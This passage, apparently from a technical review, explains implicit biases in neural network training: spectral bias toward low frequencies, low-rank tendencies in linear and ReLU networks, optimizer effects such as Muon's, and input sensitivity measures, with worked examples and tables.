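Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that training splits in this way along the eigenfunctions of the kernel, the functions that it only rescales. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the constants for a network with one hidden layer. For odd k of 3 or more, λ_k = 1/(π²k²), and for k = 1 it is 1/π² + 1/8. With time in arbitrary units, three waves compare as follows:

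| Cycles around the circle | λ_k | Time until 5% of the error remains | Error left at time 266 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 13 | practically 0% |
| 3 | 0.0113 | 266 | 5% |
| 15 | 0.00045 | 6,652 | 89% |

Training time grows as k², where k is the number of cycles, so the wave with 15 cycles takes 25 times as long to learn as the wave with 3. To test this, Basri and colleagues trained networks on one wave at a time until 5% of the error remained. The measured exponent was 1.94 for networks with one and five hidden layers, and 2.11 for a residual network with ten. The formula therefore also predicts the training time of networks much deeper than the one it describes, at least on this simple task. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, the time grew roughly as k³, and their calculations suggest that the exponent rises by about one with each further dimension.

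However, λ can be small even at low frequencies. If the network has no bias terms (constants added to the inputs of its units), λ_k is zero for every odd k from 3 upwards, so the network cannot represent a wave with 3 cycles, although it can learn one with 4.

The calculation also assumes evenly spread data. According to *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020), learning takes longer where data are sparse, so a network may fit a high-frequency wave in a dense region before a lower-frequency one in a sparse region. The same paper finds that depth weakens the bias at low frequencies, with deep networks learning frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5.

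Kalvankar found that a finite number of units or data points disturbs the low-frequency predictions only slightly as long as the kernel stays fixed. In narrow networks, the kernel changes during training, so the exact rates no longer hold. This change strengthens the lowest frequencies, which reinforced the bias in his experiments.

### Order of learning, final function and share of weight space

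Strictly, "spectral bias" refers to the order in which a network learns frequencies, but researchers also use frequency to describe the function a network ends up with and the share of weight settings that express high frequencies. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. In the sine experiment, for example, the target contains a wave of frequency 50, so a network that fits the target fully must express that wave, even if it learns it late.

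In the wide-network limit, the λ_k that make high frequencies slow to learn also penalize them in the final function. If the output starts at zero and K stays fixed, training ends at the function that fits the data with the smallest value of Σ a_k²/λ_k. A wave with 15 cycles adds 25 times as much to this sum as an equally large wave with 3. For example, Basri and colleagues trained a deep network on points with a gap in the middle, and it filled the gap with a curve made almost purely of low frequencies, although a more direct connection was available.

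This link depends on how the network is initialized. *How You Start Matters for Generalization* (2022) reports that networks whose output already contains high frequencies before training tend to generalize poorly. With a fixed kernel, training corrects only the errors on the training data, so fast oscillations between data points can remain. Two networks can therefore learn the target's frequencies in the same order but end up with very different functions.

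In image classifiers, the final function is smooth in some places and steep in others. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, confirmed the order of learning on CIFAR-10 by adding waves to the labels. The networks fitted low-frequency waves almost at once but had not fitted the highest-frequency ones after 250 passes through the data. The researchers then tracked each network's output along straight lines between pairs of images, usually at 50 to 100 blends of the two, and measured how much of its variation was high-frequency. During training, this share fell between images of the same class and rose between images of different classes.

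More accurate networks showed a larger gap between the two kinds of line. Better performance thus went with higher frequencies between classes, so it is too crude to say that better networks learn lower-frequency functions. The blends also don't look like natural photographs, so the measurements partly describe the function on inputs it would never receive in practice.

Rahaman and colleagues give an experiment and a proof about the share of weight space that functions of different frequencies occupy. They trained networks on sums of sine waves, moved the weights a fixed distance in random directions, and recomputed the amplitudes. The high frequencies faded much sooner than the low ones, which suggests that expressing high frequencies requires finely tuned weights. This experiment tests only weights near trained solutions, so sampling weights at random, as Teney and colleagues did in *Neural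 Redshift*, estimates the share more directly.

The proof shows that, among all settings with weights below a fixed size, the share with a noticeable component above frequency k shrinks at least as fast as 1/k². But the argument applies only when k is so high that no setting in this range has such a component, so the share is zero. The proof doesn't show how the share changes over the frequencies that networks do express.

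### Function frequency and image frequency

The frequencies in an image can vary independently of the frequency of the function that classifies it. Broad patches of light and dark have low image frequency, while fine textures and sharp edges have high. A classifier that sums the pixels with weights arranged in a fine checkerboard responds only to the finest detail, yet its output is linear and does not oscillate. A classifier whose output flips back and forth as the whole image brightens has high function frequency, although it uses only the lowest image frequency.

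Fridovich-Keil and colleagues varied function frequency and image frequency separately by adding a wave to the labels that oscillates as the image changes along one chosen pattern. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 learned these waves most readily when the pattern had low image frequency. A likely reason is that natural images differ little from one another along fine patterns, so a label wave along such a pattern barely varies across the data.

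On other data, networks can learn high frequencies first. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, built four data sets of small synthetic images with four classes each. In each data set, one class contained frequencies from a single band, which ranged from the lowest in one data set to the highest in another. A ResNet-18 network learned this class first in all four, even when it contained only the highest frequencies. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet photographs, networks learned images of zebras and hummingbirds fastest. The zebra images have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and the hummingbird images are weak at almost all frequencies.

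Wang and colleagues present these results as an extension of earlier work in which networks learned low frequencies first. The results do not contradict that work, which measured function frequency. If only one class contains a certain frequency band, a function that rises slowly with the strength of that band can identify the class, wherever the band lies in the input's spectrum. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) still discusses both function frequency and input frequency under the term "spectral bias".

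Wang and colleagues also looked for frequency shortcuts, small sets of image frequencies that are enough for a network to assign a class. For each class, they ranked the frequencies by how much removing each one raised the loss, then kept only the top 5% in every test image. With only the top frequencies for the zebra class, the network still recognized 80% of the zebras, but it also labelled 12% of the other images as zebras, compared with 0.2% before filtering.

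Training on images with altered textures, meant to encourage the use of shape, weakened the zebra shortcut but created one for Siamese cats. When images of other classes were filtered with the Siamese cat frequencies, the network classified 55% of them as Siamese cats. Some of these errors may arise because filtered images look so unlike the training data that the network defaults to one class. Still, the high recognition rates show that a few frequencies can provide most of the evidence for a class.

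*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* uses image frequency to measure simplicity bias in CLIP models, large networks trained to match images with text. It splits each image into low, middle and high frequencies. To measure a network's sensitivity to one band, it changes only that band, step by step, from its content in one image to its content in another. It then adds up the changes in the network's score for a class, relative to the size of the change in the image. The final measure is the sensitivity to the low band divided by the sensitivity to the high band, and a larger ratio is supposed to indicate a stronger simplicity bias.

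The ratio responds to changes that should make a network simpler. Replacing the ReLU units of one CLIP model with smoother ones raised the ratio from 1.59 to 2.42 after further training on CIFAR-10. Sensitivity to low frequencies barely changed, while sensitivity to high frequencies fell by about a third. An older measure, based on the total change in output along a straight line between two images, stayed at about 0.31. Because the new measure is a ratio, large outputs alone also don't make a network score as complex.

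The measure captures which image content a network responds to. The argument for treating a high ratio as simplicity is that using fine detail requires a function that varies rapidly, but the checkerboard classifier is a counterexample. It is linear, but it has no sensitivity to low image frequencies, so its ratio is zero and it counts as maximally complex. The classifier that flips back and forth with brightness gets a very high ratio and counts as simple. The measure therefore tracks the function's smoothness only where smoothness happens to coincide with sensitivity to low image frequencies, as it may in networks that differ only in the smoothness of their units.

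Moderate smoothing raised the model's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two newer versions of its test set from 90.7% to 92.1%, but accuracy under a standard attack that makes tiny, deliberately chosen changes to images fell from 41% to 27%. Smoothing alters the whole function, so these changes in accuracy may not come from the shift between image frequencies.

### Coordinates and activation functions

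A function's frequency depends on the coordinates used to measure it. Multiplying all inputs by 10 divides every frequency by 10 without changing any prediction. When the data lie on a curve or surface within the input space, a function can also oscillate quickly along it but slowly in the surrounding space.

Rahaman and colleagues studied this with flower-shaped curves in the plane. Let z run once around the curve from 0 to 1. With L petals, the distance from the centre is 1 + ½ sin(2πLz). Suppose the target is sin(2πLz). Along a flower with 20 petals, the target completes 20 cycles, but it also equals twice the distance from the centre, minus 2. The graph of this function over the plane is a cone that rises steadily outwards, which a network can approximate without oscillation. On a circle, the distance from the centre is constant, so the network can't use it to fit the same target.

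In the experiment, the targets were sums of waves with frequencies from 20 to 200 along the curve. The network learned the high frequencies faster when the curve had more petals, which means its spectral bias was weaker. A claim that a network learned "a high-frequency function" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the frequency is measured in the input space or along the data within it. Frequency along the data is hard to measure for photographs because nobody knows the exact shape of the data.

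Processing the inputs can also move the preferred frequency away from zero. In an example from *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026), a single number first passes through a layer of random waves. The network learns low frequencies first if the frequencies of these waves centre on zero, but if they centre on another value, it learns frequencies near that value before lower ones. The paper concludes that networks favour the main directions of variation in the data they receive, and that low frequencies are a common special case.

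The bias toward low frequencies also depends on the activation function. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, compared ReLU with the Hat function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. A ReLU unit affects the output everywhere on one side of its corner, while a narrow Hat unit affects only a short stretch of the input. Hong and colleagues analysed a network with one input and n hidden units in which training changes only the output weights. With ReLU units, the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates of learning grows as n⁴, and the rapidly oscillating parts of the error shrink slowest. With Hat units of matching width, the ratio stays bounded as n grows.

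They then repeated the experiment with ten sine waves. After 80,000 passes through the data, the loss of the ReLU network was still about 10⁻³. The Hat network reached 10⁻²² after 800 passes and fitted all frequencies at similar speeds. However, the Hat network also had larger initial weights and a different learning rate. In a test with one hidden layer, its initial weights were eight times as large as those of the ReLU network. Larger weights make the initial output oscillate faster, so part of the difference may come from the initial weights rather than the activation function.

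These results can be reconciled with *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, which presents a proof that spectral bias occurs in any model trained by gradient methods. The proof assumes almost nothing about the model and does not include a rate at which learning slows as frequency rises, so a network could learn frequencies 5 to 50 equally fast and slow down only far above them without contradicting it.

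Removing the bias over the relevant range has a drawback when labels are noisy. When Hong and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with high-frequency label noise, the Hat network had fitted every component of the target, including the noise, by step 200, while the ReLU network was still slow to fit the high-frequency part. The Hat network therefore has a much shorter early period in which it has learned the true labels but not yet the noise.

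## Low rank and dependence on few directions

Rank counts the input directions along which a function changes, while frequency measures how fast it changes. For example, sin(50x₁) oscillates quickly but changes along only one direction. A network could therefore be biased toward low rank without being biased toward low frequency, or the reverse.

### Rank, effective rank and what they describe

A matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and any matrix can be split into modes. Each mode takes the part of the input along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and outputs the result along one direction in the output space. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Its singular values are 3 and 1, so its rank is 2.

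Rank is too coarse for trained networks, because a singular value of 0.01 counts as much as one of 3 and training rarely makes any of them exactly zero. Effective rank gives small singular values less weight. In the standard definition, which Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, use, one divides each singular value by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and then computes exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). The shares ¾ and ¼ give 1.75. Other papers use variants, sometimes under the same name, and the results differ even for a matrix with only two singular values:

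| Measure | Singular values 1 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Effective rank | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| The same without the exponential | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Effective rank from squared singular values | 2.00 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Stable rank (sum of squares divided by the largest square) | 2.00 | 1.11 | 1.00 |

Papers also apply these measures to different objects.

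- **Weights:** the weight matrix of one layer or, in a linear network (one without nonlinear operations), the product of all the weight matrices.
- **Representations:** the numbers that a middle layer computes for many inputs, arranged as a matrix.
- **Input directions:** the directions along which a change in the input changes the output.

In a linear network, the rank of the product of the weight matrices equals the number of independent input directions that affect the output. In a nonlinear network, the rank of a layer's representation can differ from the number of input directions the layer depends on. For example, a layer that computes sin(x₁), sin(2x₁) and so on up to sin(100x₁) has a high-rank representation but uses a single input direction. A layer that computes only the length of the input vector has a representation of rank 1 but depends on every direction.

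### Why strong modes come first

The usual explanation for low-rank learning comes from linear networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of one hidden layer, squared error, and inputs that are uncorrelated and vary equally. The network then has to learn the modes of the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets. The strength of a mode, s, is its singular value. The network's strength in that mode is u = ab, where a is the weight from the input direction into the hidden layer and b is the weight from there to the output direction.

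The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so a mode with small weights in both layers grows slowly. If a and b start out equal,

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is a time constant set by the learning rate. As long as u is small, it grows like exp(2st/τ). It reaches half of its final strength at

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/u₀ − 1),

where u₀ is its starting value. For a target with strengths 3 and 1, and a starting value of 0.001 in both modes, training proceeds as follows:

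| Time (in units of τ) | Strong mode | Weak mode | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.00 |
| 1.33 | 1.50 | 0.014 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.052 | 1.09 |
| 3.45 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.99 | 1.75 |

When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached only 1.4% of its strength. For a while the network is close to a rank-1 matrix, but it ends with the same effective rank as the target. Like spectral bias, this mechanism determines the order of learning, and it affects the final function only if training stops early or the data leave part of the function undetermined.

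The order depends on having two layers. Without the hidden layer, the equation would be τ du/dt = s − u, and every mode would be half learned at 0.69τ, whatever its strength. The order also depends on small starting weights, because the gap between the modes widens as u₀ shrinks.

Saxe and colleagues derived the equation for specially aligned starting weights, but it also closely described linear networks that started from small random weights. A nonlinear network trained on the same task learned in similar stages, although they expected this similarity to depend on the problem.

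### Completing a matrix from some of its entries

In matrix completion, a learner sees some entries of a matrix and has to fill in the rest, which the known entries alone do not determine. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) used random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 or 10. The learner was a product of two, three or four 100 × 100 matrices, so it could have produced a matrix of any rank. All the weights started near zero. Every version recovered the missing entries when many entries were known, but when few were known, the products of three and four matrices were far more accurate than the product of two.

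Arora and colleagues proved that in a product of N matrices, each singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/N) times the gradient of the loss with respect to σ. If two singular values, 0.1 and 0.01, have the same gradient, they grow equally fast with a single matrix. With a product of two matrices, the larger one grows 10 times as fast as the smaller, with three 22 times, and with four 32 times. Depth therefore strengthens the tendency toward a few large singular values and many tiny ones. The same pattern appeared when they trained on 10,000 film ratings from the MovieLens data set.

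Gunasekar and others had proposed a rival explanation in 2017, conjecturing that this kind of training finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Minimizing the nuclear norm often lowers the rank, so the two explanations usually predict the same result. Arora and colleagues compared them in cases with too few observed entries for the minimum-norm matrix to be the true one. Gradient descent produced matrices with a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-norm solution, and the difference was larger for a product of three matrices than for a product of two.

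Razin and Cohen then found a problem in which minimizing norm conflicts with minimizing rank. The top right and bottom left entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known to be 1, and the bottom right is known to be 0. The top left entry, w, can take any value.

| w | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
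| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Minimizing the nuclear norm gives w = 0, while minimizing the effective rank means making w as large as possible. Razin and Cohen proved that if the product of the starting matrices has a positive determinant, which happens half the time under common random initializations, then w goes to infinity as the loss goes to zero. Every norm of the matrix then grows without limit, and its effective rank approaches 1. The result holds for products of two or more matrices.

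The proof relies on the fact that gradient descent with very small steps cannot change the sign of the determinant. A positive determinant means that w times the bottom right entry exceeds the product of the other two entries, which is close to 1 late in training. So when the bottom right entry has fallen to 0.01, w must be above roughly 100.

This rules out any account in which training always minimizes a norm. It is weaker evidence that training favors low rank, because every exact solution has a determinant of −1, and training that starts from a positive determinant can approach these solutions only as the matrix grows without bound. The theorem does not cover the other half of the starting points, where the determinant is negative. Razin and Cohen also report a low-rank tendency in tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions), which correspond to a type of nonlinear network. *Understanding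 Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) develops the theory for that case.

### Depth and the rank of representations

In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh and colleagues (2021) asked whether depth has a similar effect on representations, including those of nonlinear networks. They drew random weights 4,096 times for networks with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers of width 32. For each draw, they passed 256 random inputs through the network and measured the effective rank of the matrix of cosine similarities between the inputs' last-layer representations. In both linear and ReLU networks, the effective rank was lower when the network was deeper.

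Their formula omits the exponential in the standard definition. For trained networks with 2 to 16 layers and various activation functions, they plot values between about 1.4 and 2.2. The standard definition would give about 4 to 9. A reader who took the plotted values for counts of directions would greatly overestimate how far the representations had collapsed.

In linear networks, matrix multiplication explains much of the effect. If each of ten layers multiplies one direction by 3 and another by 1, the whole network multiplies the first by 59,049 and the second by 1. In random ReLU networks, low effective rank before training may instead reflect a failure to separate inputs. If a network maps all inputs to nearly the same representation, the cosine similarities between representations are all close to 1, and so is the effective rank.

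Training does not remove the effect of depth. Huh and colleagues trained networks on targets generated by a linear function of known rank until the training error reached zero. The networks' effective ranks moved toward the target's rank, but deeper networks still ended lower. Networks with 4 or 8 layers predicted new data best, so the networks with the lowest rank were not the most accurate. In another experiment, very deep networks failed to fit linear functions of high rank that shallow networks fitted perfectly. Huh and colleagues tried many training settings without fixing this, but they acknowledge that a better optimizer might, so the failure could reflect difficulty in training as much as a preference among functions that fit.

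They conjecture that in deeper networks a larger share of weight settings gives low-rank representations, and they explicitly limit the claim to representations, not functions. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), by contrast, reports that networks sampled to have high entropy, a measure of how many weight settings behave alike, have a higher effective rank in their layers. The comparison does not vary depth, so it does not test the conjecture directly.

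### An optimizer that learns all modes at the same rate

Huh and colleagues argued that if low rank came only from the architecture, it should appear with any reasonable training method. They found the bias in linear networks with several optimizers, including Adam and even random search. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) found an exception in its experiments with Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4.

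Muon sets all nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's update to approximately 1, so weak modes receive updates as large as those for strong modes. In a simplified version of Muon applied to Saxe and colleagues' linear network, the weights of every mode grow at the same constant speed in both layers. The time needed to learn a mode of strength s is then proportional to √s, so weaker modes finish first. Gradient descent learns stronger modes first because its learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

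The choice of optimizer can also affect the rank of the final solution. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate between seven input sources and seven output domains through a shared 64 × 64 layer. Each source had its own code for the same four items. The training data covered 14 of the 49 pairs of source and domain. With SGD, the shared layer ended with a rank of about 4, the number of items, and the network handled the 35 pairs it had never seen. With simplified Muon, the network fitted the training pairs equally well, but its shared layer had a much higher effective rank and it failed on the unseen pairs.

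They also trained small transformers to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, the model continued sequences with the unseen step −2 almost as well as those with step 2, and its weights were close to low rank. After training with Muon, it did poorly on the unseen step.

A feature's strength need not match its simplicity in the other senses. Dragutinović and colleagues ran an experiment on handwritten digits in which the position of a single bright pixel also indicated the class. A linear classifier can use the pixel alone, so by the number of linear pieces the pixel is at least as simple as the digit's shape. Yet SGD relied on the shape for longer than Muon did. The researchers then made the pixel brighter, which increased the feature's strength without changing the number of linear pieces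 it needs. SGD switched to relying on the pixel and lost its advantage over Muon on images without it.

### ReLU networks that do not minimize rank

Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, showed that the results for linear networks do not hold even for very small ReLU networks. Their network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and is trained on two examples. In their experiment, the two input vectors point along (1, 0.99) and (−1, 0.99), slightly more than 90° apart, and the targets are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

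A first layer of rank 1 can solve this task. One hidden unit has the weights (1, 0) and responds only to the first input, while the other has (−1, 0) and responds only to the second. But Timor and colleagues proved that gradient descent with very small steps and small starting weights never ends at such a solution. Once a unit responds to only one of the inputs, training moves its weights only along that input. The two units therefore cannot end up pointing in exactly opposite directions, which a matrix of rank 1 would require. They also proved that, with a probability of at least one in eight, the solution is not even close to rank 1.

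Of 288 training runs, 79 reached a negligible loss, and in all 79 the stable rank stayed well above 1. The other runs did not fit the data, so they are not evidence of which solution the network tends to learn.

The theorem refutes the claim that training always finds the lowest possible rank. It is weaker evidence against the looser claim that networks use few directions, because a 2 × 2 matrix has no possible rank between low and full. In the wide networks that Tsoy and Konstantinov studied, thousands of hidden units aligned with only four directions. The resulting rank is low relative to the width, but not necessarily the lowest possible.

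Timor and colleagues showed that deep ReLU networks tend to have layers of low rank, provided that training finds the smallest weights that fit the data. Suppose a two-layer network with a single nonnegative output can fit the data, and the squared weights in each layer add up to at most 100. In a 20-layer network with the smallest possible weights, the typical stable rank is then at most about 1.6, and in a 100-layer network about 1.1. The deep network can fit the data with two layers and use the rest to pass a single number along, which takes only one direction per layer. The bound is an average over layers, so a few can still have a high rank.

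Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, favors small weights, which gradient descent alone does not necessarily find. Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks*, found that SGD lowers the rank of weight matrices more strongly when weight decay is stronger, batches are smaller or the learning rate is higher. Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori, in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, derive low-rank weights at the points where training with weight decay no longer changes the weights. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) extends the argument from matrices to a notion of rank for nonlinear functions.

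Low rank lets a network produce equally large outputs with smaller weights because it concentrates the signal in fewer directions. If a layer's squared weights add up to 1 and are spread equally over r directions, the layer multiplies the signal in each direction by 1/√r. After ten layers, a signal spread over two directions has shrunk by a factor of 32, and one spread over ten directions by a factor of 100,000. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) identifies this mechanism in a simplified model of classification. With ten classes, the effective rank of the trained output scores fell as the number of layers rose. In a related model, *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) constructs solutions for K classes whose middle layers have a rank of about √K. These solutions achieve a lower penalized loss than an arrangement that gives every class its own direction.

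Low-rank solutions are not always better classifiers. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* notes that they can reach a lower training loss even though they separate the classes less well once one corrects for the size of the scores. When training uses weight decay, low rank may also result partly from this regularization, not only from a preference among functions that fit the data equally well.

### Dependence on a few input directions

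Morwani, Batra and colleagues, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity bias by the input directions that the output depends on. A network shows the bias if there are k directions, with k much smaller than the input dimension, that meet two conditions. The network's output hardly changes when one replaces the part of the input outside these directions with the same part of another example, and a new network trained only on the part outside them is still accurate. The second condition matters because relying on a few directions shows no preference if they carry all the useful information.

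Their theorem extends the one by Shah and colleagues on linear and 3-slab data. It covers data whose features are independent of one another within each class, where one feature separates the classes linearly and each of the others requires a nonlinear boundary. The network has one very wide hidden layer and starts from weights that allow its learned features to change substantially. If training with the logistic loss converges, and some technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on the linear feature, however many nonlinear ones there are.

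Shah and colleagues' theorem left open whether much longer training would make a network use the slab to move its boundary farther from the examples. In this setting it does not, because training maximizes the margin relative to the size of the weights, and bending the boundary requires larger weights. However, the theorem also favours the linear feature by requiring the two classes to be at least 2 apart along it, while along every other feature some points of opposite classes are no more than 1 apart.

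For the experiments, Morwani and colleagues used a ResNet-50 network, already trained on ImageNet, to turn each image into 2,048 numbers. They then trained a network with 100 hidden units on these numbers. Imagenette is a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, and Waterbirds shows water birds and land birds, mostly on matching backgrounds. During training, the effective rank of the first-layer weights, computed from squared singular values, fell sharply. The researchers took the strongest directions of these weights and built mixed inputs, with those directions from one image and everything else from another:

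| | Imagenette, two classes | Imagenette, ten classes | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions kept | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Accuracy on normal inputs | 93.1% | 79.5% | 91.9% |
| Mixed inputs: agreement with the label of the image that supplied the kept directions | 89.9% | 75.9% | 91.5% |
| Mixed inputs: agreement with the label of the other image | 49.5% | 9.3% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy of a new network trained without the kept directions | 91.4% | 71.9% | 89.9% |

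A few of the 2,048 directions therefore determined nearly all the predictions, even though the others were almost as informative. The Waterbirds figure of 62.5% is probably above 50% because the classes differ in size.

The results are less striking when compared with a linear classifier, which needs only one direction for two classes and at most ten for ten classes. The raw scores also changed by 25% to 34% when the researchers swapped the other directions, so the output depended on them to some extent even when the predicted label stayed the same. Because the inputs came from a network already trained to recognize objects, the experiments do not show that an image classifier depends on only a few directions in pixel space.

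A network's predictions can depend mainly on a few directions even when its weight matrix has a high rank. In a second set of experiments, Morwani and colleagues used larger starting weights, which barely move during training, and the first-layer weight matrix kept a high rank throughout. They then searched directly for a projection that preserved the network's predictions. One direction gave about 90% agreement with the original predictions on two-class Imagenette, as did six on Waterbirds. With ten classes, 15 directions gave only 68% agreement, compared with a normal accuracy of 80%.

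The definition doesn't limit how a function varies along the directions it depends on. A 7-slab depends on only one direction, and so does parity, because it is determined by the sum of the bits.

### Low rank and short descriptions

A matrix can be far simpler than another by rank but take longer to describe. The 100 × 100 identity matrix has an effective rank of 100, the highest possible for its size, but its description is very short because it just returns its input unchanged. Multiplying a column of 100 random numbers by a row of 100 random numbers gives a matrix of rank 1 that takes 199 numbers to specify, or about 3,200 bits at 16 bits each.

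Among matrices with no other pattern, those of lower rank also have shorter descriptions. A typical 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 takes 975 numbers to specify, while one of full rank takes 10,000. Arora and colleagues used random matrices of this kind in their completion experiments, so the experiments' success is equally consistent with a bias toward low rank and a bias toward short descriptions.

The identity is a patterned target whose modes all have strength 1. Under Saxe and colleagues' assumptions, a linear network therefore learns all 100 modes at the same time, without passing through a low-rank stage.

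Now suppose that the training data give only the diagonal entries of a 100 × 100 matrix, all equal to 1. The identity matrix fits, and so does the matrix of all ones, which has rank 1 and an equally short description. For a product of two matrices with very small random starting weights, the equations predict that training reaches neither. At first, the gradient of the loss amplifies the random starting weights equally in every direction. The result has ones on the diagonal and random entries of about 0.1 in size everywhere else. Its effective rank is roughly 60, and a full description would list thousands of random numbers. At least in this model, low rank emerges only when the data make the weights grow faster in some directions than in others.

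## Low sensitivity to changes in the input

The sensitivity of a Boolean function at an input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. Average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs, and maximum sensitivity is the largest value at any input. Parity is as complex as a function can be when measured by sensitivity, though it is simple by a measure that counts input directions.

For the majority function on three bits, no single flip changes the output at 000 or 111, so the sensitivity at those inputs is 0. At 001, flipping either 0 changes the output but flipping the 1 does not, so the sensitivity is 2. The other five mixed strings also have sensitivity 2, so the average is (2 × 0 + 6 × 2)/8 = 1.5. The parity function on three bits has an average sensitivity of 3, because every flip changes the output at every input.

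| Function of three bits | At 000 | At 001 | At 111 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND (1 only for 111) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Parity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With n bits, parity has an average sensitivity of n, a typical random function about n/2, and majority about 0.8√n. Dividing the average sensitivity by n gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output. For functions of bits, low average sensitivity is also a form of low frequency, because it limits the weight of parities over many bits, which are the high-frequency components.

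### Continuous inputs

Inputs such as images can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so studies measure sensitivity to them with slopes. A network's Jacobian is the table of slopes showing how fast each output changes with each input. In 2018, Novak and others measured its size as the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, averaged over test inputs. Geometric complexity, which Dherin and others introduced in 2022, averages the squared size over the training inputs. The function 3x₁ + 4x₂ has slopes 3 and 4 everywhere, so its Jacobian has size 5 and its geometric complexity is 25.

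Unlike the Boolean measure, slope-based measures depend on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying a network's raw scores by 10 multiplies their geometric complexity by 100 without changing any predicted labels. Slopes can also miss changes between data points. A function that is flat around every training example and jumps halfway between them has a geometric complexity of zero.

### How many flips a random network tolerates

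In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) calculated how many input bits one has to flip to change the output of a random ReLU network. Their networks are very wide, have Gaussian random weights, and return 1 or −1 according to the sign of a final score.

Flipping one of n bits changes this score by about 2/√n of its typical size. Random flips partly cancel, so h of them shift the score by about 2√(h/n) of its typical size, and reaching zero takes roughly n/4 flips. Simulations of random flips gave about n/3. Choosing the most effective bit each time takes far fewer flips, because all the steps go in the same direction and the largest of n random steps is about √(2 ln n) times a typical one. This rough argument gives √(n/(8 ln n)) flips, and the full proof has 2π in place of the 8.

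| Number of bits | Random network: nearest input with a different output | Random network: random flips needed | Typical function: nearest | Typical function: random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 flips away | 33 | 1 | 2 |
| 784 | 4.3 flips away | 259 | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 13 flips away | 3,300 | 1 | 2 |

These are averages. In the simulations with 100 bits, 38% of inputs still had a neighbour one flip away with a different output.

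A very short program can compute parity, but flipping any one input bit changes it, so De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability of a random network computing it shrinks exponentially with n. This does not mean parity is rarer than a typical function, because the total probability is divided among 2^(2ⁿ) functions and the average function's probability, 1/2^(2ⁿ), shrinks much faster than exponentially.

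De Palma and colleagues tested whether training removes the effect by training 400 networks to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, with each of the 784 pixels reduced to one bit. The nearest input with a different output was still about 4.3 bit flips away for random strings. It was 10.5 flips away for correctly classified test images and 2.3 for misclassified ones.

### Nearly constant outputs

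A function can have low sensitivity just because it almost always returns the same output. The AND of 20 bits returns 1 for one string in a million, and its average sensitivity is 0.00004. More generally, if a function returns 1 on a share p of all inputs and is otherwise random, flipping a random input bit changes its output with probability 2p(1 − p). That probability is 50% for a balanced function but only 9.5% when p is 5%. Random networks often return one output much more often than the other, so part of their low sensitivity could come from this imbalance.

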